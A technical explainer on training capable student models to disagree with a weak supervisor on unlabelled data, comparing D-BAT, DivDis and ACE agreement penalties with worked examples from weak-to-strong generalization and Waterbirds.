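# Training student models to disagree with a weak supervisor on unlabelled data

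## Why a student might be trained to disagree with its supervisor

Developers usually train a machine-learning model on examples labelled with the right answer. On hard tasks, the person or model supplying the labels (the *weak supervisor*) gets some of them wrong, and a more capable model trained on those labels (the *student*) can learn the mistakes along with the task. One proposed remedy is to train the student to fit the labels it has, while penalising it on other, unlabelled inputs for giving the answer the supervisor would give.

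The problem matters most to people who expect AI systems to surpass human judgement. Developers steer today's language models largely by having people rate their outputs. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this stops working once nobody can judge the outputs reliably, such as when a model writes a million lines of complicated code. Nobody can yet experiment on a superhuman student, so the paper uses a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one as the student.

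### Weak-to-strong training

The procedure has three steps. The experimenters first fine-tune a small pretrained model (that is, train it further for one task) on true labels. They then have that model label a fresh set of examples, and fine-tune the large model on its answers. Finally they fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling for what the student could have done. The usual score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

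PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with true labels. In one experiment by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that labelled 56.6% of test photographs correctly. A student built on a newer vision model reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on true ones. It recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, for a PGR of about 0.415. A smaller student reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels but had a higher PGR, 0.578, because it reached just 63.7% with true labels. PGR measures how much of a particular student's ability the training brought out, so it is a poor way to rank students against each other.

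On a set of language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly at GPT-2's level. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a 2026 study with small Qwen models, used the same measure, performance gap recovered (PGR). Two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after a week with existing methods, and a team of Claude agents then reached 0.97. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, that gain vanished in production.

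### Random errors and systematic errors

A student can sometimes outperform the supervisor that labelled its data, which is a little surprising. Whether it can do so depends heavily on the kind of mistakes in the labels.

Suppose a supervisor mislabels one example in ten at random. Nothing about an example predicts whether its label is wrong, so with enough data the student learns the pattern in the correct labels. If the supervisor instead mislabels every question above a certain length, the mistakes also form a pattern, and the student can learn that too.

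Burns and colleagues tested how systematic and random label errors affect a student, using a dataset of science questions. Their supervisors were simple linear classifiers that used only some of the numbers a language model computes about each question. The student had all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor's answers exactly, and it barely improved on its supervisors. In a second version, the experimenters randomly flipped true labels until they were exactly as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels, and the student did far better than the labels it was trained on. In a third, they added random noise to one supervisor's answers. The student's accuracy rose to about that supervisor's own, because training removed the added noise but not the supervisor's mistakes.

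*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact version of this for linear students and squared error. It splits the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, of size *r*, and a part the student cannot represent, of size *u*. In the simplest case, the supervisor's total error is *r* + *u* and the student's is *c* + *r*, where *c* is the error the student would make even with true labels. The student therefore has the lower error exactly when *u* is larger than *c*. In the paper's two-dimensional example, the supervisors have an average error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other.

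Under that formula, a more expressive student has a smaller *c*, but it can also copy more of its supervisor's errors. It is unclear how far this applies to large language models, because they are not linear learners and Burns and colleagues measured less copying by their larger students. Burns and colleagues also warned that future models may be much better at imitating people than their students were at imitating small models.

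### When a background passes for a bird

Systematic errors often occur because the supervisor relies on the wrong property of the input. The *intended feature* is the property the labels were meant to track. A *spurious feature* is a property that predicts the labels in the training data but not elsewhere.

The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of images that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinary image classifier fitted the training set perfectly and scored 97.3% on new images, weighted to the same mix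 of birds and backgrounds. It scored 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

This is an *incomplete* spurious correlation, because a few labelled photographs break the pattern. A developer who knows which ones they are can focus training on whichever combination the model currently does worst on. Sagawa and colleagues raised the worst-case score to 86.0% by using this method and stopping training early to prevent memorisation.

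If every photograph in which bird and background disagree is removed, the spurious correlation becomes *complete*. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) treats this case separately because the usual remedies need those photographs. A rule that goes by the bird and a rule that goes by the background now give the same answer on every labelled photograph, so they have the same training loss. Collecting more photographs of the same kind, or testing on held-out ones, does not distinguish them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) makes the more general point that any two functions with near-zero error on the labelled distribution must make nearly identical predictions there, so those predictions give no reason to prefer either function. In practice, the learner's own bias determines which rule it learns, usually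 the one based on the most salient feature.

Unlabelled photographs can help if some of them show a mallard in a bamboo forest. The student isn't told what kind of bird these photographs show, but the two rules give different answers on them, so a training procedure can use them to check whether two models have learned different things. The share of unlabelled inputs on which the candidate features give different answers is the *mix rate*. If it is zero, unlabelled data are no better than labelled data for this purpose.

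Such photographs do not show which rule was intended. Li and Cai also prove a version of this. They construct two worlds with the same inputs and the same supervisor answers, differing only in the hidden correct answers. A student trained on a given supervisor ends up worse than that supervisor in one world and better in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two worlds, but a few trusted labels on the right inputs can. Using such labels to choose among trained models is called *disambiguation*. For birds against backgrounds, a single correct label on the mallard in the forest would be enough.

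### The proposal

Suppose a weak supervisor classifies images of birds by their background, while the student could learn to recognise the birds themselves with the right training. The proposed method trains one or more students to fit the available labels and penalises them for giving the supervisor's answer on unlabelled inputs. If several features fit the labels and the supervisor relies on a misleading one, the penalty should push students towards the others, which may include the intended feature.

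The *anchor* is the fixed model that the students are trained to disagree with, here the weak supervisor. Several students trained together form an *ensemble*, and each one is a *member*. The *agreement penalty* is the extra term in the loss, and the *penalty strength*, λ, is its weight relative to fitting the labels.

When there are only two possible answers, a student can correct its supervisor's mistakes by disagreeing with it. If the supervisor calls a mallard in a forest a landbird, a student that disagrees must call it a waterbird, which is correct. But the supervisor correctly classifies a mallard on a lake, so disagreeing there makes the student wrong. The penalty for agreeing is the same in both cases, so limiting disagreement to the supervisor's mistakes depends on the labels and on what the student already knows about birds.

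Training a student to disagree may not make it learn a different feature. Lee and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one model gives the opposite of another's answer on every unlabelled input, yet both rely on the same feature. A student that could tell the unlabelled photographs from the labelled ones might do this. It would classify the labelled photographs by their backgrounds and give the opposite answer on the unlabelled ones, which would satisfy both parts of the objective without teaching it anything about birds.

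The evidence should establish which feature the student finds when it is pushed away from the supervisor's, and how much accuracy on the labels it loses as a result. No published experiment seems to test exactly this combination of a fixed weak supervisor and a penalty for agreeing with it on unlabelled inputs, so the evidence has to come from related work. Burns and colleagues used a fixed weak supervisor but no agreement penalty. Lee and colleagues, and Daniels and colleagues, trained models to disagree with one another on unlabelled inputs, but their main experiments had no weak supervisor.

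### Where the labels come from

The second question has no single answer, because "the available labels" can mean quite different things. Take a supervisor that judges purely by background, and suppose that bird and background conflict in 5% of ordinary photographs. Simple arithmetic then gives the share of labels that each rule would match:

| Source of the labels | Bird rule | Background rule |
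|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels, on easy photographs only | 100% | 100% |
| The supervisor's labels, on ordinary photographs | 95% | 100% |
| Half of each | 97.5% | 100% |

Trusted labels on easy cases come from somebody who labels only what they can judge with confidence. Every label is correct, but the easy cases may be exactly those in which the spurious feature agrees with the intended one. A student that has learned about birds fits all of these labels, so in principle the agreement penalty need not worsen its fit. But the student's rule may still be wrong on the hard cases. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles and then tested them on hard ones, where they did about as well as the same models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports a failure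 closer to the bird example. The target on LIAR, a dataset of political statements, was factual correctness, but nearly all of the methods tested, including ones that learn from easy examples, gave answers that tracked political leaning more closely. None of these experiments included an agreement penalty.

The problem is harder when the labels come from the supervisor itself, because the spurious feature then fits them better than the intended feature does. Fitting the labels perfectly means agreeing with the anchor, so the two halves of the objective conflict directly. A student that classifies birds correctly is penalised on one label in twenty.

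More informative photographs do not obviously help either if the supervisor labels them. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) tested ordinary weak-to-strong training, again without an agreement penalty, on Waterbirds and three similar image datasets. Students of a supervisor trained on skewed data outperformed it when the photographs it labelled for them were equally skewed, but their advantage shrank as those photographs became more balanced. A plausible explanation is that a balanced set contains many more mallards in forests, and a supervisor that relies on backgrounds mislabels many of them. Training with an agreement penalty requires these same photographs, but without labels.

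A mixture of trusted and supervisor labels is probably the most realistic arrangement, since a developer who can check a few answers can rarely check them all. Its value depends on which answers the developer checks. Trusted labels on easy photographs make the bird rule look more accurate, as in the last row of the table, but only a trusted label on a photograph that breaks the correlation, such as a mallard in a forest, counts against the background rule.

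## How the agreement penalty is built

A student trained to disagree with its supervisor minimises a loss with two parts:

L = (average of ℓ over labelled inputs) + λ × (average of A over unlabelled inputs)

The labelled part, ℓ, is the ordinary training loss. For a classifier it is usually *cross-entropy*, minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives to the label. A is the agreement penalty, and setting λ to zero gives ordinary training on the labels. The published methods use much the same ℓ but differ in how they define A and in which model serves as the anchor.

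The published recipe closest to the proposal is D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues introduced in *Agree to Disagree* (2022). They train one classifier in the usual way and freeze it. They then train a second classifier to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the frozen one on unlabelled inputs. Their anchor is therefore another ensemble member, and it learned from the same labels as the student. But the penalty uses nothing except the anchor's output probabilities, so a developer could put a weak supervisor in its place without changing the algorithm. (Product-of-experts training also keeps a biased model fixed, but uses its predictions on the labelled inputs.)

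### One training step

In the example of the supervisor that judges birds by their background, the training program draws some labelled and some unlabelled photographs at each step. It looks up the supervisor's answers on the unlabelled ones, which it can compute once in advance because the supervisor never changes. It then runs the student on both sets, adds the two parts of the loss, and adjusts the student's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

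With two classes, D-BAT's penalty on an unlabelled input is

A = −log(a₀s₁ + a₁s₀)

where a₀ and a₁ are the probabilities that the anchor gives to the two answers, and s₀ and s₁ are the student's. If each model picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities, the sum inside the logarithm would be the chance that they picked differently.

Now write *a* for the anchor's probability for its own preferred answer, and *p* for the student's probability for that same answer. The penalty becomes −log(a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p). If the anchor is certain, *a* is 1 and the second term vanishes, which leaves

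A = −log(1 − p)

With two classes, if the supervisor assigns all its probability to one label, the agreement penalty is the cross-entropy loss for the opposite label. Penalising agreement is therefore the same as flipping all of the supervisor's labels on the unlabelled inputs and training on the flipped labels with weight λ.

Suppose the student gives the right label for a labelled photograph a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. The unlabelled photograph shows a mallard in a forest. The supervisor calls it a landbird, and the student gives "landbird" a probability of 0.7, for a penalty of −log(0.3), or 1.20. If λ is 0.1, the total loss is 0.23, and slightly more than half of it comes from the penalty. The update lowers the student's probability for "landbird".

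Real supervisors are rarely certain, so a developer has to decide whether to keep their probabilities or round them to 0 or 1. The decision matters most when the student already agrees with the supervisor. If the student gives the supervisor's answer a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of that answer is 0.99 when the supervisor's probability is 1, about 0.07 when it is 0.9, and zero when it is 0.5.

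D-BAT's original penalty therefore has the least effect where the supervisor is unsure, which is where a well-calibrated supervisor is most likely to be wrong. Rounding removes this imbalance but also throws away the information about which answers are doubtful.

### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, a student can disagree with the supervisor in several ways. Pagliardini and colleagues handle this by merging the classes into two groups, such as "the anchor's answer" and "everything else", and applying the two-class formula. When the anchor is certain of its answer, this again gives −log(1 − p).

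*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) uses a different formula to detect when a classifier already in use is receiving data on which it should not be trusted. The test trains new classifiers, called *constrained disagreement classifiers*, to fit the original labels while disagreeing with the existing classifier on the new inputs. If they can disagree with it unusually often, the data have probably changed in a harmful way. The anchor here is a fixed base model of the same type as the students.

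With K classes, their penalty is the *disagreement cross-entropy*:

A = −(1 / (K − 1)) × (sum of log s over every class except the anchor's answer)

where *s* is the student's probability for a class. It is lowest when the student gives the anchor's answer no probability and divides its probability evenly among the others. For learners that do not use gradients, such as random forests, Ginsberg and colleagues get the same effect by copying each unlabelled input K − 1 times. Each copy carries a different one of the remaining labels and a weight of 1/(K − 1).

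The even spread causes trouble, because a student that settles on one alternative pays for neglecting the rest. Compare two students on a five-class problem:

| Student's probabilities | Its answer | Disagreement cross-entropy | −log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 on the anchor's answer, 0.15 on each other class | Same as the anchor's | 1.90 | 0.51 |
| 0.04 on the anchor's answer, 0.93 on one other class, 0.01 on each of the rest | Different | 3.47 | 0.04 |

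Disagreement cross-entropy gives the lower penalty to the student that still agrees with the anchor.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues analysed this kind of failure in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (December 2025). A developer wants to maximise λ times the disagreement rate on unlabelled inputs, minus the error rate on labelled ones. Gradient methods cannot do this directly, because a count of disagreements changes in jumps, so they minimise a smooth substitute, or *surrogate*. A surrogate is *Bayes consistent* if minimising it also maximises the real quantity, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. Marchant and colleagues proved that neither disagreement cross-entropy nor a loss that Rosenfeld and Garg proposed in 2023 is consistent when there are more than two classes. With two classes, both losses are equivalent to −log(1 − p), which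 is consistent.

The failures occur on inputs that can appear both with and without a label, where the label matches the anchor's answer. Suppose there are ten classes, such an input is equally common in both sets, and λ is 2. If the student changes its answer, it loses one unit on the labelled data and gains two on the unlabelled data, so it should change. But under disagreement cross-entropy, the best student gives a probability of 1/3 to the anchor's answer and about 0.07 to each of the other nine, so the anchor's answer still ranks first. By the formulas in the paper, the student would not switch until λ exceeded 9, although switching is worthwhile as soon as λ exceeds 1.

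Marchant and colleagues propose −log(1 − p) as the replacement, which is what D-BAT's penalty becomes when the anchor is certain. In the same example, the best student again gives the anchor's answer a probability of 1/3, but it can divide the remaining 2/3 in any way among the other classes, and it disagrees with the anchor if it puts all of that on one class.

Marchant and colleagues state that this loss is consistent for any number of classes. That guarantee seems to need a further condition, because in the example a student that spreads the 2/3 evenly has the same loss and still gives the anchor's answer. Unlike disagreement cross-entropy, the new loss does at least allow the right solution.

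The replacement also did better in practice, finding a larger value of the real quantity than Rosenfeld and Garg's loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and data shift. Marchant and colleagues also repeated Ginsberg and colleagues' test on heart-disease records with five severity levels. With only ten new patients, the area under the detection curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.821 to 0.908. In both experiments, the anchor was a fixed model under evaluation, and the goal was not to train a more accurate student.

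None of this matters when the supervisor answers yes or no or picks the better of two responses, but −log(1 − p) is the better default when it chooses among many answers.

### Independence and selective disagreement

The penalty −log(1 − p) is lowest when the student contradicts the supervisor on every unlabelled input. That much disagreement is right only if the supervisor is wrong on all of those inputs. Two other methods aim for less disagreement.

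Lee and colleagues designed theirs, DivDis, around the fact that a model and its exact opposite rely on the same feature. They train members to be statistically independent, so that one member's answer gives no information about another's. The members are separate output *heads* on one shared network, and they all train at the same time, so the anchor for each member is another member that is itself changing. The penalty is the *mutual information* between two members' answers on unlabelled inputs:

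I = sum over all pairs of answers (i, j) of P(i, j) × log(P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)))

Here P(i, j) is how often one member answers *i* while the other answers *j*. Mutual information is zero when the members' answers are unrelated. If there are two classes and each member chooses them equally often, mutual information is highest when the members always agree or always disagree.

A member could reduce its mutual information with the others to zero by giving the same answer to every input, since a constant answer is independent of any other. Lee and colleagues therefore add an optional second penalty, which keeps each member's overall mix of answers close to an expected mix, such as the one in the training labels. The full loss is the sum of the members' label losses, plus λ₁ times the mutual information between each pair, plus λ₂ times this second penalty.

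Pagliardini and colleagues object that mutual information is a property of a whole set of answers, so estimating it takes large batches, whereas D-BAT's penalty works on one input at a time. They also give an example in which minimising mutual information leads to the wrong model. The labelled points lie in two diagonally opposite quarters of a square, and the unlabelled points lie in the other two. A classifier that uses height and one that uses left-right position both fit the labels, but they contradict each other on every unlabelled point. With the height classifier fixed, maximising disagreement finds the left-right one, but minimising mutual information finds a diagonal boundary that mixes the two features.

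The example suits D-BAT because the mix rate is 100%. According to Daniels and colleagues, the correct pair of models is guaranteed to minimise D-BAT's loss only at that rate. The same guarantee for DivDis requires the features to be independent on the unlabelled data, which typically means a mix rate of 50%. Neither condition is likely to hold for a student and its weak supervisor, because a useful supervisor is usually right well over half the time.

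Daniels and colleagues' own method, ACE, needs only a lower limit on the mix rate. It trains members to disagree confidently on a limited number of unlabelled inputs and leaves the rest alone. With two members and two classes, the program first multiplies one member's probability for answer 0 by the other's probability for answer 1. This gives the chance that the two disagree in that direction on a given input. The program selects the *k* inputs with the highest chance and trains the members to give those two answers on them. It then does the same with the answers reversed:

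A = (1/k) × (sum over the top k for 0 and 1 of [−log m₁(0) − log m₂(1)]) + (1/k) × (sum over the top k for 1 and 0 of [−log m₁(1) − log m₂(0)])

where m₁ and m₂ are the two members' probabilities. The developer sets *k* from the assumed minimum mix rate. A minimum of 10% on 1,000 inputs gives 50 in each direction. In practice the minimum starts at zero and rises during training, so the members begin with the few inputs on which they already differ most.

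ACE has no fixed anchor, but its formula suggests an anchored version. What follows is a construction, and no published experiment seems to have tried it. Replace one member with the supervisor and freeze it. The terms for that member are now constants, so they no longer affect training. If the supervisor's answers are certain, each remaining term is −log(1 − p), and the selected inputs are those on which the student gives the supervisor's answer the lowest probability:

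A = (1/k) × (sum of −log(1 − p) over the k selected inputs in each direction)

This is D-BAT's penalty, restricted to the inputs on which the student is already closest to disagreeing.

To see how the three penalties treat different students, take 100 unlabelled photographs. The supervisor calls 50 of them waterbirds and 50 landbirds, and it is wrong about ten in each group. Suppose every student is confident, and the developer runs anchored ACE with a minimum mix rate of 20%, which selects 20 photographs:

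| Student | Photographs on which it agrees with the supervisor | Mutual information with the supervisor | Selected photographs on which it agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the supervisor | 100 | 1 bit | 20 |
| Always correct | 80 | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| Unrelated to the supervisor | 50 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Always contradicts the supervisor | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

D-BAT's penalty grows with the number of agreements, so it is lowest for a student that always contradicts the supervisor. Mutual information is lowest for a student whose answers are unrelated to the supervisor's. Both penalties are therefore higher for the correct student than for a much less accurate one. Anchored ACE barely penalises any of the three students, so the labels would have to rule out the contradicting and unrelated ones. It loses its advantage if the developer sets the minimum disagreement rate above the supervisor's true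 error rate, because the correct student would then have to change some correct answers to reach it.

Anchored ACE also depends on how the student ranks the photographs. A student that has largely copied the supervisor may be least sure about photographs with ambiguous backgrounds, such as a pond half hidden by trees. The penalty would then encourage disagreement on those photographs instead of on mallards in forests. Splitting the selection equally could also do harm if the supervisor often mistakes waterbirds for landbirds but seldom the reverse. Daniels and colleagues' variant for uneven data, which ranks both directions in a single list, would suit such a supervisor better.

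### What a fixed anchor changes

An ensemble whose members are all trained to disagree with the same supervisor may not become diverse, unlike one whose members are trained to disagree with one another. With two classes, a student can contradict the supervisor in only one way, so two students that both reject "landbird" must both answer "waterbird". If every student minimised the penalty perfectly, they would all give identical answers on the unlabelled photographs.

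The loss for such an ensemble is the sum of the students' separate losses, and no term connects one student to another. Unless their training differs in some other way, training five students amounts to running the same procedure five times from different random starting weights.

An extra penalty for agreement between students does not fully solve this, because when a supervisor and two students answer a two-way question, at least two of them must agree. D-BAT's procedure for larger ensembles penalises each new member for agreeing with any of the earlier ones. Suppose the supervisor confidently gives one answer and the first student confidently gives the other. If *p* is the probability the next student assigns to the supervisor's answer, its penalty is proportional to −log(1 − *p*) − log *p*. This is lowest when *p* is 0.5, so the penalty trains the student to be undecided on that input.

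Ginsberg and colleagues diversify an ensemble around a fixed base model by training each new classifier to disagree with that model only on the inputs where every earlier classifier still agrees with it. This suits their test, which counts the inputs on which at least one classifier differs from the base model. It is less obviously useful for correcting a weak supervisor. If the first student learned to recognise birds, it would already contradict the supervisor on every photograph the supervisor got wrong. The penalty would then push later students to disagree only on photographs the supervisor got right. If the first student corrected only some of the mistakes, the remaining corrections might be scattered across several students, so that no single student made all the corrections.

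With more than two classes, students can disagree with the supervisor by choosing different classes from one another. The −log(1 − p) penalty allows this but doesn't encourage it. Disagreement cross-entropy discourages it by pushing every student towards the same uniform distribution over the classes the supervisor didn't choose.

A fixed anchor has an advantage over training all the models together. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Liu and colleagues studied ensembles trained to minimise the loss of their combined prediction. That loss equals the members' average individual loss minus a term for their diversity. Members can therefore increase their diversity by moving their predictions in opposite directions that cancel out in the average, which the paper calls *learner collusion*. If the right answer is 10, two members that predict 5 and 15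 look diverse and have a perfect average, but each is off by 5.

They found that diversity of this kind did not carry over to new data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, five copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, reached 62.7% accuracy when trained jointly and 68.1% when trained separately. Separate training also did better for the other seven architectures they tried.

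Jeffares and colleagues used no weak supervisor and optimised the ensemble's own loss, so applying their result to anchored students is an inference. But the mechanism requires at least two models that can both change, and a frozen supervisor cannot change its answers to cancel out a student's. Freezing the anchor also avoids the problems Pagliardini and colleagues had when they trained both D-BAT models at once. Training was unstable, and in a two-dimensional test neither model learned the simplest rule.

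The agreement penalty does not prevent a student from creating useless disagreement on its own, for instance by treating unlabelled photographs differently from labelled ones. If a developer adds a penalty that links several students, those students could also collude.

### Choosing among the trained students

Lee and colleagues suggest three ways to get the information that disambiguation requires.

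In *active querying*, the program adds up the differences between the members' predictions on each unlabelled input, and a person labels the inputs with the largest totals. The developer then keeps the member with the highest accuracy on those labels. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default to choose between two members, and in some experiments one label was enough.

In *random querying*, somebody labels a random sample instead. They can do this before training starts, but many labels will be wasted on inputs where the members agree. If two members differ on 5% of inputs, a random sample of 16 has a 44% chance of containing none of those inputs.

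The third option needs no new labels. Visualisation tools such as Grad-CAM highlight the parts of an image that most affect each member's answer, so a person can check whether a member relies on the bird or the background.

With anchored students, active querying should include the supervisor in the comparison. Otherwise, when the students all contradict the supervisor on an input, they agree with one another, so the differences add up to zero and the program will not select that input, even though such inputs are where the developer most needs a label. It also makes sense to include a student trained without the penalty, in case the disagreements turn out to be mistakes.

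Pagliardini and colleagues instead chose the model with the highest accuracy on a labelled validation set. This worked in their experiments with planted spurious features because they had randomised those features in the validation images. They also suggest averaging the models' predictions, which avoids choosing one model. But when two models confidently disagree on a two-way question, the average is close to 50–50, which signals uncertainty without correcting the supervisor.

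Choosing a student by accuracy requires labels that are more reliable than the supervisor's. If the supervisor labels the selected inputs, a student that copies it will score 100%. Anyone who can recognise a mallard can provide the missing label for birds, but for a million lines of code that nobody can judge, the developer would have to find disputed cases that somebody can settle. The students and the supervisor may mostly disagree about cases that nobody can settle.

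## What the mathematics says about which feature is found

When a student disagrees with its supervisor, it corrects some answers and gets others wrong. If there are only two possible answers, a short formula gives the net effect. Let *a* be the supervisor's accuracy on the unlabelled inputs. The *disagreement rate*, *d*, is the share of those inputs on which the two answer differently. The *precision of disagreement*, *q*, is the share of disagreements where the supervisor is wrong.

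If the supervisor is wrong and the student disagrees, the student must be right. These corrections add *dq* to its accuracy. Disagreements with correct answers subtract *d*(1 − *q*), so

student accuracy = a + dq − d(1 − q) = a + d(2q − 1)

Disagreement therefore helps only if *q* exceeds one half. For a supervisor that is right 80% of the time:

| Disagreement rate (d) | Precision (q) | Student accuracy |
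|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A student that picks its disagreements at random gets a *q* of 0.2, because the supervisor is wrong on 20% of all inputs. A student that always disagrees gets the same *q*, and its accuracy is 20%, compared with the supervisor's 80%.

The better the supervisor, the harder it is to get *q* above one half. Suppose a student disagrees with 70% of its supervisor's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, the student is 86% accurate, but if the supervisor is 95% accurate, the student is only 89% accurate, because there are many more right answers for it to get wrong. To match a supervisor with accuracy a, the student must be a/(1 − a) times as likely to disagree with a wrong answer as with a right one. That ratio is 4 for the 80% supervisor and 19 for the 95% one.

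A developer might raise *q* by finding out where the supervisor tends to be wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activations whether its answer was correct. They trained it on questions with known answers and applied it to other datasets in the same format. The area under the curve was 0.92 for general-knowledge questions and 0.83 for a set of hard mathematics problems, though the predictions became less reliable when the format changed. They used the predictions to discard doubtful labels, and did not penalise agreement. A developer could also use them to penalise agreement only where the supervisor is probably wrong, but nobody seems to have tried this.

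With more than two answers, a student can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one. Let *s* be the share of the supervisor's rejected mistakes for which the student finds the right answer. Then

student accuracy = a + d(qs − (1 − q))

and the student gains only if *q* exceeds 1/(1 + s). If it finds the right answer half the time, *q* must be above two thirds. If there are five possible answers and it guesses among the other four, *q* must be above 0.8. Even perfectly placed disagreements bring less: with *a* at 0.8, *d* at 0.2, *q* at 1 and *s* at 0.5, the student's accuracy is 0.9.

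### Three features that fit the same labels

The agreement penalty depends on how often a student disagrees, but the student's accuracy also depends on *q*. This is a problem when there is more than one alternative to the supervisor's feature.

Suppose every labelled waterbird appears against water in a photograph with a blue tint, and every labelled landbird appears against land in a photograph without one. A student can fit these labels by using the bird, the background or the tint. The supervisor uses the background. The bird and the background indicate different labels in 20% of the unlabelled photographs, so the supervisor is 80% accurate on them. The tint and the background indicate different labels in 50% of them, independently of whether the supervisor is wrong.

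The table compares students by the feature they use. Its values apply when the supervisor is certain of its answers, calls half the photographs waterbirds and makes mistakes equally often in both directions, and when each student gives its own answer a probability of 0.99.

| Feature the student uses | Disagreement rate | Accuracy | D-BAT penalty | Mutual information with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
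| Background | 0% | 80% | 4.61 | About 1 bit |
| Bird | 20% | 100% | 3.69 | About 0.28 bits |
| Tint | 50% | 50% | 2.31 | 0 bits |

All three students fit the labels equally well, so both methods favour the one with the lowest penalty, which in each case is the tint-based student. Weakening the penalty does not change the order. The result also does not depend much on the tint being unrelated to the supervisor's mistakes. Even if the tint-based student corrected all of those mistakes, it would still change 30% of the answers from right to wrong, for an accuracy of 70%.

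One solution is to train the student to disagree at a particular rate. If the developer knows that the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, the loss can include a term that grows as the disagreement rate moves away from 20% in either direction. The bird then has the lowest loss, because the disagreement rate is 20 percentage points from the target for the background and 30 for the tint.

If anchored ACE requires the student to disagree with the supervisor on at least 20% of photographs, the student can't just copy the supervisor, but both the bird and the tint meet this requirement. To rule out the tint, the developer would also need an upper limit on the disagreement rate.

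Even an exact target doesn't distinguish between two features with the same disagreement rate. Suppose all the labelled waterbirds face left and all the labelled landbirds face right. On the unlabelled photographs, the direction a bird faces disagrees with the background 20% of the time, again regardless of whether the supervisor is wrong. A student that uses direction hits the target, but its accuracy is 68%, as in the third row of the first table. A student could also hit the target by disagreeing on any 20 photographs in every 100. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose those 20, and only one is right. The labels and the student's own learning biases have to exclude the others.

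The developer also has to estimate the supervisor's error rate. A hundred trusted labels on randomly chosen photographs would usually give an estimate within about eight percentage points of the true value. But the same labels would also show that the bird-based student was right on all 100 photographs and the direction-based one on about 68. A developer with enough labels to set the target well can probably use them to choose the right student directly.

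Daniels and colleagues suggest estimating the mix rate without trusted labels by raising ACE's minimum rate in steps and keeping the highest value at which the loss on held-out data remains low. With a fixed supervisor, this would measure how much disagreement the labels allow, which could be much more than the supervisor's error rate. In the example, the loss would still be low at 50%, because a student could use the tint.

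Daniels and colleagues give one reason to hope that a student will find a meaningful feature. ACE's emphasis on confident disagreement pushes the boundary between answers into regions with few examples. If the boundaries between human concepts also fall where examples are sparse, as they do between bird species with few intermediates, ACE should favour those concepts over arbitrary mixtures of features. But a photograph's tint may divide the data as cleanly as the species of bird it shows. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that members can still learn to disagree by using unrelated features.

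### When the correct features have the lowest loss

A reasonable minimum standard for a disagreement penalty is that no other models score better than the correct ones. Daniels and colleagues call a loss that meets this standard *proper*, a term from the theory of scoring forecasts. They prove under what conditions each of the three methods is proper for a pair of members that should learn two features with complete spurious correlation.

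The proofs use the fact that none of the penalties can fall below zero. Some pair of models can always reach zero, so the loss is proper exactly when the correct pair reaches it too. This is where the conditions mentioned earlier come from: a mix rate of 100% for D-BAT and independent features for DivDis. The features are independent when the mix rate is

r* = P(C₁ = 0) × P(C₂ = 1) + P(C₁ = 1) × P(C₂ = 0)

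where C₁ and C₂ are the answers given by the two features. For uneven data, r* can be quite different from the usual 50%. In one dataset of celebrity portraits, the features are hair colour and gender, and 98% of the photographs on which they conflict do so in the same direction. There the condition for DivDis held at a mix rate of 75%.

ACE's penalty is zero for the correct pair if enough inputs conflict in each direction to fill the selection. Otherwise the program has to select some inputs on which the correct features don't give the required answers, and these add to the correct pair's penalty. A minimum can therefore be too high for one direction even if it doesn't exceed the total share of conflicting inputs. In the version of Waterbirds with complete spurious correlation, 40% of the unlabelled photographs conflict in one direction and 10% in the other. A minimum of 50% matches the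 total, but splitting it equally requires 25% in each direction, and only 10% conflict in one of them. The highest minimum that works with an equal split is 20%.

These results concern two ensemble members, but the same reasoning works when one model is a fixed supervisor that is certain of its answers and the other should learn to be correct:

| Penalty | When a perfectly accurate student has the lowest penalty |
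|---|---|
| D-BAT | The supervisor is always wrong |
| Mutual information | The supervisor's answers are unrelated to the correct ones |
| Anchored ACE | The minimum for each kind of mistake is no higher than the supervisor's true rate |

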